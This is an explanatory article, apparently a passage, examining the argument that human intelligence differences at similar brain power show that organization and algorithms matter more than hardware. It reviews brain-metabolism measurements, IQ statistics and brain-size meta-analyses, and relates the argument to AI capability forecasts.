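# Differences in human intelligence at nearly constant brain energy use

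## What is the argument from human differences?

The argument from human differences is that a brain's arrangement and the procedures it follows matter more to its capability than the energy it uses. A human brain runs on roughly 15 to 20 watts, about as much as a low-end laptop, and proponents take that figure to be much the same in every healthy adult. Yet people differ widely in what they can work out and learn. Some proponents also conclude that artificial intelligence (AI) could become far more capable without more chips or electricity.

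### Test scores and IQ

Psychologists measure differences in thinking skills with cognitive tests, of which there are thousands. In one, a person copies a flat pattern with blocks. In others, people give the meanings of words, repeat a string of digits in reverse order, or work out the rule behind a set of abstract figures. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, cite a common definition of what such tests are meant to measure: "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly. They also stress that the tests do not measure many human differences, including cognitive ones.

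A raw score of 31 right answers out of 60 means little by itself, so test makers compare it with the scores of a large sample of people of the same age and convert it to an IQ, on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD) of 15. The SD is the usual measure of spread, calculated as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. IQ scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, so about two thirds of people score within one SD of the mean, between 85 and 115, and about 2 percent score above 130. An IQ shows where a person stands relative to other people, not an absolute amount of intelligence, so someone with an IQ of 130 does not have 30 percent more intelligence than someone with an IQ of 100.

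### Correlation, variance explained and slope

Much of the evidence on brains and intelligence comes as correlations, which are easy to misread. Suppose four students study for one, two, three and four hours and then score 53, 51, 59 and 57 on a test. Those who studied longer tended to score higher, but not in every case. The correlation (r) measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from -1, where one always falls as the other rises, through 0, where there is no straight-line trend, to 1, where both always rise together. For these students r is 0.71.

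The square of the correlation, here 0.5, is the share of the variance (the SD squared) in scores that the hours explain. If a teacher predicts each score from the hours with the best-fitting straight line, the errors have half the variance of the original scores. The slope of that line is 2, so each extra hour goes with two more points on average.

Now take four other students who study for the same numbers of hours and score 51, 52, 53 and 54. The correlation is 1, so the hours explain all of the variance, but the slope is only one point per hour. Hours of study predict scores better in this group than in the first, even though each extra hour goes with half as many extra points. The slope equals the correlation times the SD of the scores divided by the SD of the hours. Neither measure alone is enough to establish that studying caused the scores.

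The same thing happens with real data. Deary and colleagues report that people's test scores at age 11 correlate at 0.6 to 0.7 with their scores at about 80, which is strong for measurements taken seven decades apart. Childhood scores correlate with mortality at only about 0.15 to 0.2, but scoring one SD higher in youth still goes with a 20 to 25 percent lower risk of various illnesses and of death up to several decades later.

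### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, meaning that people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. The general factor, or g, is a statistical summary of this tendency.

To extract it, researchers give a varied sample of people a battery of different tests and rescale every test to the same mean and SD. They then look for the weighted sum of the scores that spreads people out the most, holding the total of the squared weights fixed, since otherwise bigger weights would always win. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component, and a person's value on it serves as an estimate of g. (Factor analysis, a close relative, first sets aside the variance peculiar to each test.) In the simplest case, where a battery has k tests and every pair correlates at the same r, the component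 captures a share of the total variance equal to

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

With ten tests that all correlate at one third, the share is (1 + 3) / 10, or 40 percent, which is close to what psychologists find. John Carroll reanalyzed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century. According to Deary and colleagues, every one contained a general component, which accounted for around 40 percent of people's differences in performance and sometimes more. The rest comes from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, skills specific to one test, and measurement error, such as the effect of having a good day.

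Deary and colleagues say that Stephen Jay Gould, a paleontologist and prominent critic of intelligence testing, was wrong to call g a necessary outcome of the statistical method. The method will extract some component from any data, but the formula shows that this component would capture only 10 percent of the variance in ten unrelated tests. The choice of tests also has little effect on g, since the factors from two different and diverse batteries correlate highly.

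Nobody knows what causes the pattern. Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman, showed how all the tests could correlate without a single general ability behind them. So it would be a mistake to picture g as a part of the brain, or as a quantity like the speed of a processor.

### Brain power and the cerebral metabolic rate

Brain power is the energy a brain uses per second, in watts. No instrument measures it directly, so researchers calculate it from the fuel the brain consumes. Brain cells run on a molecule called ATP, which they make mostly by burning glucose with oxygen. Because the brain stores very little fuel, the amount it takes from the blood is a good guide to the amount it uses. The cerebral metabolic rate is the amount of oxygen (CMRO2) or glucose (CMRglc) the brain consumes per minute.

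The classic way to measure the brain's oxygen use is to multiply its blood flow by the difference in oxygen between the blood entering and leaving it. *Where Is the Oxygen?* (2025) quotes the physiologist Seymour Kety, who put the average at close to 3.5 milliliters of oxygen per minute for every 100 grams of brain, or about 50 milliliters per minute for the whole organ. Burning glucose releases about 21 joules per milliliter of oxygen, so 50 milliliters a minute comes to 1,050 joules a minute, or 17.5 watts. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) give about 17 watts in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, a review of research on the brain's energy use. They add that the brain makes up 2 percent of the body's weight and 20 percent of its resting metabolism.

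"The same energy use" could mean the same rate per 100 grams of brain tissue or the same total for the whole brain. At Kety's rate, a 1,400-gram brain would use about 17 watts and a 1,200-gram brain about 15, even though their tissue would be equally active per gram.

For glucose, researchers mostly use positron emission tomography (PET). They inject a radioactive compound similar to glucose, which brain cells absorb and begin to process but cannot finish processing, so it stays in the cell where the scanner can detect it. The scan shows how much glucose the cells take up, but not what happens to it afterwards. This slightly affects the conversion to watts, because some glucose is not burned. Complete burning would use six molecules of oxygen for each molecule of glucose, but Kety's figure was 5.54, which he attributed to other processes that use glucose without burning it. Quanta Magazine's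 *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) notes that the brain can also make some ATP from amino acids, though glucose supplies the vast majority. Cerebral blood flow, a third measure, is even less direct, because when a region becomes more active, its blood flow rises by more than its oxygen use does.

Jamadar and colleagues also estimate that a demanding mental task raises the brain's energy consumption by only about 5 percent over rest. That figure often comes up in discussions of the brain's steady energy use, but it describes a change within one brain, and the argument from human differences depends on comparing the brains of different people.

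### Hardware, organization and algorithm

Writers who make the argument often run together three things that can vary separately.

In computing, the amount of hardware means the number and speed of the chips. In a brain, it means the number of cells and connections, which volume roughly indicates. Brain power here means the rate at which the brain uses energy, and two brains could draw the same wattage with different numbers of cells.

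Organization is how the cells and connections are built and arranged. Jamadar and colleagues describe a network in which most connections are short and join neighboring regions, while a few long ones run between highly connected hubs, so that only a few steps separate any two regions. This layout affects how much a brain can do with a given amount of energy, because long-distance communication takes up to 35 times as much energy as computation in local circuits. Two brains with the same number of cells and the same total energy use could therefore still differ in how much of that energy goes to long-distance signals.

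An algorithm is the procedure by which a brain or a machine learns and solves problems. A child can find 47 times 86 by adding 47 to itself 85 times or by long multiplication, which gives the same answer in far fewer steps. Neuroscientists have proposed that the brain uses algorithms that save work in a similar way. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts what its senses will deliver and deals mainly with the errors in its predictions, which would save it from processing every signal in full.

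A programmer can replace a computer's program without changing its chips, but a brain's algorithm and hardware can't be separated so cleanly. Learning changes the connections between cells, so a new procedure usually involves a small change in the brain's organization too. In an artificial neural network, by contrast, the connections between units are defined in software, and a developer can change them on existing chips. The energy needed to send a signal is a physical property in both brains and computers, so a developer can't remove it by changing the software.

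### The four steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. People's brains use nearly the same power.
2. Their abilities differ greatly.
3. So organization and algorithms, not power, make the difference.
4. So AI can gain much capability without more hardware.

The first two steps are claims about measurements. Step 3 is an inference by elimination, so its strength depends on whether the list of possible causes is complete. Upbringing, schooling, health and motivation might also produce differences in ability, and so might the amount of brain tissue, since brain volume correlates modestly with test scores. Step 4 is an analogy between brains and machines.

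*Without a trajectory change, the development of AGI is likely to go badly* (Max H, 2023) contains nearly all of this in a few paragraphs. Max H argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would very probably end in catastrophe unless governments slowed its development. Max H posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, and entered it in the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, which a large grant-making organization had set up to draw out arguments on such questions. Max H noted at the time that the essay had attracted little engagement.

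In the essay, Max H argued that human-level thinking is not especially hard to create, because evolution managed it on a computer of about 10 watts (a footnote gives the range of estimates as 10 to 20). Max H wrote that all modern humans run on nearly the same hardware and receive nearly identical amounts of "training data", meaning both the evolutionary history of the species and the experience of a single lifetime. People still differ in capability, and Max H took this as evidence that large differences can result from "even small changes to the structure, algorithms, and learning curriculum of a mind". Max H concluded that small adjustments to an AI's architecture, learning algorithms and curriculum could bring large gains before anyone improves or adds to the hardware.

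Unlike the four steps, this version starts from the premise that people share nearly the same hardware. That is a broader claim than equal wattage, which this version mentions only as a fact about human brains in general. It also adds curriculum, meaning what a mind learns from and in what order, to structure and algorithms as a source of difference. The remark about equal amounts of training data serves to rule out the explanation that capable people have taken in more data.

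Max H also argued that if about 20 watts are enough for dangerous thinking, as eight billion people demonstrate, a legal limit on unlicensed computing power would have to be well below what GPT-4, a leading model of the time, had required. As algorithms improved, the limit might have to fall below what its predecessor, GPT-3, had required. On this view, licensing and monitoring only the largest training runs would not hold back progress for long.

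An older argument starts from the same premise but treats step 2 differently. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, a 2019 LessWrong post, recounts the reasoning of the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that because all humans have nearly identical hardware, the distance from the "village idiot" to Einstein must be short on any scale that also includes chimpanzees and machines. AI would then pass through the human range very quickly. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, set out the same reasoning and called it "superficially plausible". The similarity of human brains has therefore been used to argue that differences in ability are small and also, when combined with the premise that they are large, that a slight change in design can have a large effect.

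Part of the disagreement is over the word "ability". The *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* post distinguishes competence, what someone can do now, from learning ability, how readily someone acquires a new skill. Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, would beat a novice while blindfolded, but he has played for hours a day since the age of five. A competence gap of that size is weak evidence about the gap in learning ability, and it is not obvious whether step 2 requires a gap in competence or in learning ability.

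Each step raises questions that evidence can address:

| Step | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| 1. People's brains use nearly the same power | Do people's brains really use the same amount of energy, and does the amount predict ability? |
| 2. Their abilities differ greatly | How large are the gaps between people in absolute terms? |
| 3. Organization and algorithms, not power, make the difference | How closely does brain size go with intelligence? Does a weak correlation mean that size matters little? What else differs between the brains of people who score high and low? How much can ability change in the same brain? |
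| 4. AI can gain much capability without more hardware | Do AI systems with the same compute (the arithmetic operations that training or running them takes) differ as much as people do? What follows for AI on limited hardware? |

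## Do people's brains really use the same amount of energy, and does the amount predict ability?

Step 1 of the argument is only roughly true. A person's brain uses energy at a steady rate whether they are resting or thinking hard, but the rate differs between people. Repeat scans of young adults suggest that the lasting differences have a standard deviation of about 14 percent of the average, or roughly 2 watts. Researchers have found only weak and inconsistent links between these differences and test scores, though most studies were too small to detect a weak link reliably.

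### Thinking hard adds less than a watt

A demanding task adds only about 5 percent to the brain's 17 watts, or less than one watt. Jamadar and colleagues took the 5 percent from a 2010 review by the neurologist Marcus Raichle rather than calculating it from pooled scans. Another review, *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* (2025), covers the few experiments that have tracked glucose use in the whole brain during a task. Their results range from no significant change to a rise of about 10 percent.

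Energy use in single regions changes by much more, perhaps by as much as 50 percent. But as the regions that a task needs become more active, others become less active, especially the default mode network, a set of regions that are more active when the mind wanders. This reverses when the task ends. Even professional chess does not seem to be an exception. *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* cites a laboratory study in which professionals did not use significantly more energy during a match than at rest, although popular articles say players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day during tournaments.

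The other 95 percent goes to work that never stops. Jamadar and colleagues break down energy use in gray matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses, where cells pass signals to each other. Signaling takes about 70 percent, most of it at the synapses. Another 20 percent maintains the voltage across the membranes of cells that are not firing, and about 11 percent goes to basic cell maintenance (the figures are rounded). In white matter, which is mainly long-distance wiring, signaling takes only 18 percent and upkeep takes the rest.

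Much of this signaling has little to do with a person's current task. The brain also consolidates memories, regulates breathing, heart rate and temperature, and wanders to past and imagined future events. Nobody knows exactly how much energy each of these jobs uses. Jordan Theriault, a neuroscientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that he suspects most of the energy goes to predicting what will happen next, so the brain can prepare the body for it.

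Neurons apparently can't save much energy by not firing. Some spontaneous firing is probably needed to stop toxic oxygen compounds from building up inside them. When researchers kept mice short of food, neurons in the visual cortex fired as often as before and saved energy by controlling their resting voltage less tightly.

Two brains can be equally steady in their energy use and still use very different amounts. One might use 13 watts at rest and 13.65 during a task, while the other uses 19 watts at rest and 19.95 during a task, a 5% increase in both.

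### Blood flow differs twofold between healthy adults

In *Brain glucose extraction is fixed at 10% despite twofold variability*, Duffy, Caldwell and colleagues (2025) combined resting measurements from eight studies at one Canadian university. The 75 participants were healthy, physically active and between 21 and 41 years old. The researchers used ultrasound to measure blood flow in two neck arteries and doubled the sum to cover both sides. They also drew blood from an artery and the vein that drains the brain to see how much oxygen and glucose the brain had removed.

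Blood flow to the brain was below 500 milliliters a minute in the tenth of participants with the lowest flow, and above 1,000 in the tenth with the highest. Brains that received less blood removed a larger share of its oxygen, so energy use differed less than blood flow did. The share averaged 33 percent and was 1.4 percentage points higher for every 100 milliliters a minute less flow.

That offset only part of the difference. Between a person with a flow of 500 and one with 1,000, the share fell by 7 points, but it would have had to halve to keep oxygen use equal. By the slope that Duffy and colleagues fitted, the person with the higher flow used about 17 milliliters more oxygen a minute. At 21 joules per milliliter, that is nearly 6 watts. (The study also reports an R² of 0.85 for oxygen extraction, but this describes a model that includes carbon dioxide levels, sex and other factors, so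 flow alone does not explain 85 percent of the variance.)

Unlike oxygen, glucose was removed from the blood in about the same proportion, 10 percent, whatever the blood flow. When the researchers put both on a common scale, glucose uptake rose 1.6 times as steeply with flow as oxygen use did, so people with high flow took up more glucose than they burned with oxygen. Processing glucose without oxygen yields about 95 percent less energy than burning it, so comparing people by glucose uptake alone is likely to exaggerate how much their brains differ in energy use.

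In a critical commentary, two other physiologists, Nybo and Rasmussen, pointed out that glucose extraction varies within a person, readily rising when an experimenter lowers blood flow. They also warned that a correlation could be spurious because researchers use blood flow to calculate glucose and oxygen use, so it appears on both sides of the comparison.

In a reply under the same title, Duffy, Caldwell and colleagues (2026) agreed that extraction changes when conditions change, but said that their study compared different people at rest. They added that such experiments often lower the flow by changing carbon dioxide levels, which also directly affect the brain's metabolism. On the second objection, they conceded the mathematical dependency but argued that errors in measuring flow would be random and cancel out when they compared oxygen with glucose.

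The reply is adequate for that comparison, which was the purpose of the study, but less so for the question of whether people's brains use different amounts of energy. Suppose two people both have a true flow of 750 and use the same amount of oxygen, but the ultrasound measures 700 for one and 800 for the other. The second person's calculated oxygen use will be 14 percent higher, and higher flow will seem to go with higher energy use. Random errors alone can produce this pattern, so the true gap is probably smaller than 6 watts.

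Brain size may also explain some of the gap, since a larger brain needs more blood. Duffy and colleagues got the same overall results for blood flow per 100 grams of brain, but they estimated each person's brain mass from averages for age and sex, which ignores differences in brain mass among people of the same age and sex.

Blood flow can also vary for reasons unrelated to energy use. Blood with less hemoglobin carries less oxygen, so the brain needs more blood flow. Caffeine narrows blood vessels and can cut flow by up to 30 percent. *Components of day-to-day variability of cerebral perfusion measurements* (Ismaili, Vestergaard and colleagues, 2018) measured flow relative to brain volume twice, several months apart, in 13 healthy people aged 52 to 68 who were allowed to drink coffee as usual. The lasting differences between people had a standard deviation of 19 percent of the average, which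 fell to 8 percent after adjusting for hemoglobin and caffeine.

In 11 young men who had avoided caffeine for six hours, the lasting differences were smaller, at 9 percent before the same adjustment and 7 percent after it. A study that uses blood flow as a stand-in for brain energy may therefore be detecting mild anemia or that morning's coffee.

### From oxygen use to watts

Measurements of oxygen use avoid much of this problem. Madsen, Lindberg and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of cerebral blood flow, oxygen metabolism, and lactate and N-acetyl-aspartate concentrations*, scanned 26 healthy adults aged 18 to 35, half of them women. They used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to measure blood flow into the brain and the oxygen left in the blood leaving it, and they measured hemoglobin from a blood sample.

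At the first scan, the brains of one group of 10 people used an average of 143 micromoles of oxygen per 100 grams of brain per minute (standard deviation 33), and those of the other 16 people averaged 156 (standard deviation 36). A micromole is a millionth of a mole, the unit chemists use to count molecules.

To turn the first figure into watts, take a brain of 1,300 grams:

- 143 micromoles per 100 grams × 13 = 1,859 micromoles of oxygen a minute for the whole brain, or 0.00186 moles.
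- Burning one mole of glucose releases about 2,800 kilojoules and takes six moles of oxygen, so each mole of oxygen corresponds to about 467 kilojoules.
- 0.00186 × 467,000 joules = about 868 joules a minute.
- 868 / 60 = about 14.5 watts.

The same steps convert the SD of 33 to 3.3 watts. For the other group, they give 15.8 watts with an SD of 3.7. These figures assume that everyone's brain weighs the same, so the SDs reflect only differences in energy use per gram.

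Taken at face value, an SD of 3.3 watts would mean that about a third of people fall outside the range from 11 to 18 watts. Other measurements show a similar spread. *An investigation of cerebral oxygen utilization, blood flow and cognition in healthy aging* (Catchlove, Macpherson and colleagues, 2018) reports SDs for oxygen use in gray matter of 21 percent of the average in adults under 45 and 17 percent in adults over 55. However, part of any such spread comes from instrument error and from people's state on the day they were measured.

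### How much of the difference lasts?

Repeat scans can separate lasting differences between people from temporary ones. If each person has a stable level of brain energy use, and every scan adds a fluctuation unrelated to the one before, then the correlation between two scans equals the share of the variance that comes from the stable levels.

Madsen and colleagues scanned the group of 16 again after four to seven weeks. The R² between the two scans was 0.29, a correlation of 0.54, so only about half of the variance came from lasting differences between people. Half the variance, averaged over the two scans, corresponds to an SD of about 22 micromoles, which is 14 percent of the average, or 2.2 watts. The fluctuations within each person were about equally large.

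This estimate is rough because it comes from only 16 people. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.06 to 0.82, so nearly all of the spread could be temporary, or most of it could last. The correlation after a week was higher in the group of 10, at about 0.75.

Two scans about an hour apart in the same session agreed much better, with an R² of 0.89. The differences between them imply an error of about 9 micromoles, or 0.9 watts, in a single scan. Agreement was worse over longer gaps. Nobody had modified the scanner, so Madsen and colleagues think the brain's oxygen use itself changes over days and weeks.

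But there is reason to doubt that real changes in oxygen use explain all of the fluctuation. They also report that a study using PET to measure oxygen use at intervals of 3 to 54 days got much more consistent results. *Assessing the repeatability of absolute CMRO2, OEF and haemodynamic measurements from calibrated fMRI* cites two PET studies in which repeated measurements of the same person's oxygen use varied by only about 5 percent. If everyone's oxygen use really rose and fell by 14 percent from month to month, PET should show it too. Part of the fluctuation may instead come from errors that stay the same within a session but change between sessions, such as those caused by a slightly different position in the scanner.

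Glucose scans also suggest much of the difference between people lasts. In *Fully Integrated PET/MR Imaging*, researchers scanned people twice. For six brain networks, the agreement between the two scans was 0.68 to 0.78, on a scale where 1 means all of the differences last. People differed by about 25 percent at the first scan and 15 percent at the second.

Some of the lasting variation may be related to sex. In the younger adults Catchlove and colleagues studied, women's gray matter used 39 micromoles more oxygen per 100 grams than men's, a difference of about a quarter. Madsen and colleagues found higher blood flow in women but no difference in oxygen use, so the finding isn't settled.

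If a standard deviation of 2.2 watts is about right and brain power use is normally distributed around 15.8 watts, then 95 percent of healthy young adults would fall between roughly 11 and 20 watts. The usual range of 15 to 20 watts is therefore too narrow to describe individuals. A person near the top of the wider range would use nearly twice as much power as one near the bottom.

This is a problem for the argument that energy can't cause differences in ability because everyone's brain uses the same amount. We could still rule energy out as a cause by showing that the amount does not predict ability.

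### Do people whose brains use more energy score higher?

The most direct evidence for a positive link comes from Takeuchi, Taki and colleagues (2011), in *Cerebral Blood Flow during Rest Associates with General Intelligence and Creativity*. They recruited 63 university students in Japan, with an average age of about 22, and analyzed data from 62. The students took Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of 36 abstract puzzles that correlates strongly with g. The researchers then measured the students' blood flow in an MRI scanner while they lay with their eyes closed.

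Students with higher scores tended to have higher blood flow in their gray matter. The standardized coefficient, which resembles a correlation, was 0.27 after adjustment for age, sex, mood and creativity. Each additional correct answer was associated with about half a milliliter more blood per minute for every 100 milliliters of gray matter. If scores and blood flow were unrelated, chance would produce a link at least this strong about 3.5 percent of the time (p = 0.035).

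Mood predicted blood flow just as well as the Raven score did, also with a coefficient of 0.27. Students in a worse mood had higher flow, so the measurement partly reflected how people felt that day. Takeuchi and colleagues ran many analyses on the same students and asked readers to treat the result with caution until someone replicated it. They also noted that university students cover only part of the range of ability.

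Even a real link between brain energy use and ability would not show that using more energy makes people more capable. Takeuchi and colleagues suggest that more capable people may have more cell components in their cortex, which need more blood to maintain. The extra blood flow would then be a by-product of brain structure.

Catchlove and colleagues measured oxygen use itself in 31 adults aged 21 to 44 and 29 aged 55 to 75, and timed their responses on memory and attention tasks. Oxygen use in gray matter did not predict performance on either kind of task in either age group. In the older group, higher blood flow predicted slower responses on the attention tasks, the opposite of the Japanese result. After adjustment for age, sex and education, each additional 10 milliliters of blood a minute went with responses about 2 milliseconds slower. The older adults' blood flow had an SD of 158 milliliters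 a minute, so people one SD apart in flow would differ by about 35 milliseconds, more than half an SD in response time.

But a negative result in 30 people is weak evidence. If the true correlation between oxygen use and performance were 0.2, a study of that size would produce a significant result only about one time in five. Speed on simple tasks is also a narrower measure than the Raven test, which requires people to work out unfamiliar rules.

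In a much larger South Korean study, *Resting State Glucose Utilization and Adult Reading Test Performance*, Lee, Yi and colleagues (2020) scanned 271 people aged 55 to 87 without cognitive impairment. They estimated each person's IQ from a test of reading irregular words aloud, a skill people tend to keep even when other abilities decline. Those with higher estimated IQs used more glucose in parts of the frontal lobes and in a region that processes touch. The correlation was 0.21, so glucose use in these areas explained about 4 percent of the variance in estimated IQ.

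Even that figure is probably too high, because Lee and colleagues searched the whole brain for areas that correlated with the scores and then calculated the correlation in those areas. This method favors areas where chance has strengthened the correlation.

The scans also did not measure total energy use. Lee and colleagues divided the glucose signal in each area by the signal in the pons, a part of the brainstem. If one person's brain used 20 percent more glucose than another's in every area, including the pons, the ratios would be the same for both. The result therefore concerns how a brain distributes its glucose, and it is at least as consistent with the view that organization matters as with the view that power matters.

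Age complicates the Korean result too. Glucose use in the frontal lobes tends to fall with age, and early Alzheimer's disease lowers it in other regions. Lee and colleagues adjusted for age and repeated the analysis without the 36 people who had significant deposits of amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's. The correlation rose slightly, to 0.23, so undetected Alzheimer's is unlikely to explain the correlation. But the participants' average age was 69, so the correlation might still reflect how well their brains have aged, and might not exist in 25-year-olds.

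The three studies do not show that people whose brains use more energy are more capable, but they do not rule out a modest link. The highest correlation among the main results, 0.27, would explain about 7 percent of the variance in scores, and it comes from blood flow in a small sample of students. With 62 people, a true correlation of 0.2 would reach significance only about one time in three, when chance raised the observed value to about 0.25 or higher. Significant results from small studies therefore tend to overstate the link.

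Measurement error, by contrast, weakens the observed correlation. If only about half of the variance in a single scan reflects lasting differences, a true correlation of 0.3 between oxygen use and test scores would appear as about 0.22 in the data. A good study would measure oxygen use in several hundred young adults, ideally more than once, and give each a full battery of cognitive tests.

### Neural efficiency

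According to the neural efficiency hypothesis, more able people's brains use less energy to do the same task. Marsman, Mandl and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligence and Brain Efficiency*, summarize the idea as "not simply more is better, but rather, more *efficient* is better". Takeuchi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people with higher intelligence scores had lower metabolic rates while working on cognitive tasks. Combining this with their own result, they suggest that more able people's brains are more active at rest but less active during a task.

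For the brain as a whole, this is hard to reconcile with the 5 percent figure. If a task adds so little, people whose brains use more energy at rest will nearly always use more during the task too, so a clearly positive correlation between resting energy use and ability could hardly turn clearly negative a few minutes later. The two findings could both be true if they concern different regions, or if the resting result reflects blood flow and not energy. Even a brain that used no extra energy for a task would save less than 1 watt, which is under half the SD of the lasting differences in energy use between people.

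In 23 healthy adults, Marsman and colleagues measured two brain signaling chemicals rather than energy use: glutamate, which excites cells, and GABA, which inhibits them. People with less GABA relative to glutamate in the frontal cortex did better on working memory, with a correlation of -0.80. Neither chemical correlated significantly with total IQ. Poor-quality scans reduced the usable sample below 23, and the researchers tested many combinations of measures, so the true correlation with working memory is probably weaker.

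Practice may be a clearer case of efficiency than differences between people. According to *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap*, experiments that follow people over time typically find that energy use is highest while they learn a completely new skill and can fall back to the resting level after training. The same brain then does the task better with less energy. This supports the idea that a change in procedure or organization can improve performance without more power, though only for a practiced skill.

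None of these studies compared people's total brain energy use with their test scores. Takeuchi and colleagues measured blood flow relative to the amount of tissue, Catchlove and colleagues did the same for oxygen, and Lee and colleagues compared one part of the brain with another. At the same rate per gram, a larger brain uses more energy in total, so if people with larger brains score higher, people whose brains use more energy may too.

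## How closely does brain size go with intelligence?

People with larger brains tend to score higher on intelligence tests, but the link is weak. The best estimates of the correlation run from about 0.24 to 0.3, so brain volume explains roughly 6 to 9 percent of the variance in intelligence. At a correlation of 0.25, if two people were picked at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher IQ about 58 percent of the time. Genetic evidence suggests that brain size itself causes part of the link. Yet men and women score about the same, even though men's brains are much larger on average.

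### How the estimate fell

Until the late 1980s, researchers comparing brain size with intelligence in living people mostly had to measure heads from the outside. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*, cite a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones) that found a correlation of only about 0.19 between such measurements and intelligence.

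In 1991, Willerman and colleagues published the first study to compare intelligence with brain size measured directly by MRI. They studied 40 college students and reported a correlation of 0.51, but later papers differ on which students that number describes. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, give it for all 40, while Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, list it for the 20 men and give 0.33 for the 20 women.

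Other teams soon repeated the study, and meta-analyses followed. Gignac, Vernon and Wickett combined 14 samples in 2003, McDaniel combined 37 in 2005, and Pietschnig's group combined 120 in 2015. In *Brain volume and intelligence* (2017), Gignac and Bates reanalyzed the 32 samples of healthy adults from the 2015 collection. Pietschnig's group then expanded the collection to 194 samples and 26,764 people, about a fifth of them patients with conditions such as autism or schizophrenia. The correlation was 0.23 overall and 0.24 in healthy people.

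| Year | Authors | People | Correlation as measured | Corrected for narrow samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Willerman and colleagues | 40 | 0.51 | – |
| 2003 | Gignac, Vernon and Wickett | 858 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 2005 | McDaniel | 1,530 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 2015 | Pietschnig's group | 6,778 | 0.24 | – |
| 2017 | Gignac and Bates | 2,305 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 2022 | Pietschnig and colleagues (healthy people only) | 23,403 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

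With a sample of only 40, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.51 runs from 0.24 to 0.71, so the first result is only just compatible with today's estimates. But chance should have made some early results too low and others too high, leaving the average about right.

The average was too high because high correlations were more likely to be published. Small studies tend to reach significance only when chance raises the result. If the true correlation is 0.24 and many teams each study 40 people, the significant results will average about 0.4. If only those results are published, a meta-analysis will also average about 0.4.

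For the 2015 meta-analysis, Pietschnig's group asked other researchers for unpublished correlations between brain size and intelligence. The published results averaged 0.30 and the unpublished ones 0.17. In the 2022 data, the correlation in healthy people fell by about 0.05 per decade of publication. *Using Simulations to Explore Sampling Distributions* (2025) concludes that, in general, researchers need much larger samples to estimate a correlation than they tend to think.

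Publication bias exaggerated the link but did not create it. Pietschnig and colleagues used several statistical methods to estimate the correlation without this bias, and most gave values between 0.20 and 0.26. Gignac and Bates checked whether the significant p-values bunched just under the usual threshold of 0.05, as they would if researchers had reanalyzed random data until something looked significant. Most were far below it.

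In their 2022 analysis, Pietschnig and colleagues entered zero for 30 of their 454 correlations, which lowers their estimate slightly. They did this when a paper described a correlation as non-significant without giving the number and its authors did not reply to a request for it.

### Better tests and wider samples

Gignac and Bates argued that 0.24 is too low for two reasons. The first is that many studies recruit people who differ less in intelligence than the general population does. University students, for example, include few people with low IQs. With less variation in scores, the same relationship between brain volume and intelligence produces a lower correlation. Researchers can correct for this with the formula

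corrected r = u × r / √(1 + (u² − 1) × r²),

where u is the SD of scores in the population divided by the SD in the sample. If a group of students has an SD of 12 IQ points instead of 15, u is 1.25, and a measured correlation of 0.27 becomes 0.33.

The second reason is that many studies use short tests, which are noisy measures of g. Gignac and Bates sorted the samples by test quality. An excellent measure has at least nine different tests, covers three or more kinds of ability and takes at least 40 minutes. A single test, even a strong one like Raven's matrices, counts only as fair. After they corrected for narrow samples, the correlation was 0.21 with fair measures, 0.32 with good ones and 0.39 with excellent ones. They concluded that the true value is about 0.40.

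However, the 13 samples with excellent measures contained only 565 people, or about 43 each. Long tests are expensive, so studies that use them tend to be small, and publication bias inflates the results of small studies the most. Test quality itself does seem to matter, though. When Pietschnig and colleagues controlled for the year of each result and whether it had been published, excellent measures still gave correlations about 0.06 higher than the rest.

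### 432 analyses side by side

Two careful teams can reach different answers from the same studies because each must choose which to include and how to combine them. Pietschnig and colleagues give the example of a well-known paper that found that hurricanes with female names were deadlier than those with male names. Of 1,728 reasonable ways to analyze the data, only 37 gave that result.

To avoid depending on one set of choices, they ran every combination of a list of defensible ones. They selected the data in 27 ways: adults, children or both; healthy people, patients or both; and excellent tests, weaker tests or both. They did the calculation in 16 ways, combining four versions of the correlation (such as with or without the correction for narrow samples) with four methods of averaging. All 432 analyses (27 × 16) gave a positive correlation, ranging from 0.10 to 0.37, with most in the 0.20s.

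The analysis that gave 0.37 used healthy children and adolescents, excellent tests and the correction for narrow samples. The same analysis for all ages gave 0.34. So even with choices close to those of Gignac and Bates, the larger collection of studies gives less than 0.40. Pietschnig and colleagues also drew 100,000 random subsets of the healthy samples, and the middle half of the results fell between 0.24 and 0.26, so the estimate does not depend on a small group of studies.

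The 432 analyses show that a typical study will find a correlation of about 0.24 between brain size and a typical test score, but many of them include patients or weak tests. The argument from human differences is about ability itself, so it makes sense to give more weight to healthy people and good tests. With that weighting, the 2022 data suggest a correlation of around 0.3.

### One large sample

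A single large study avoids most of these problems because it uses one protocol and the researchers can commit to publishing whatever they find. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used data from a British health project that scanned volunteers' brains on identical machines. The researchers registered their main hypotheses and methods in advance. The participants were 44 to 81 years old, and 18,426 of them had a scan and at least one test score.

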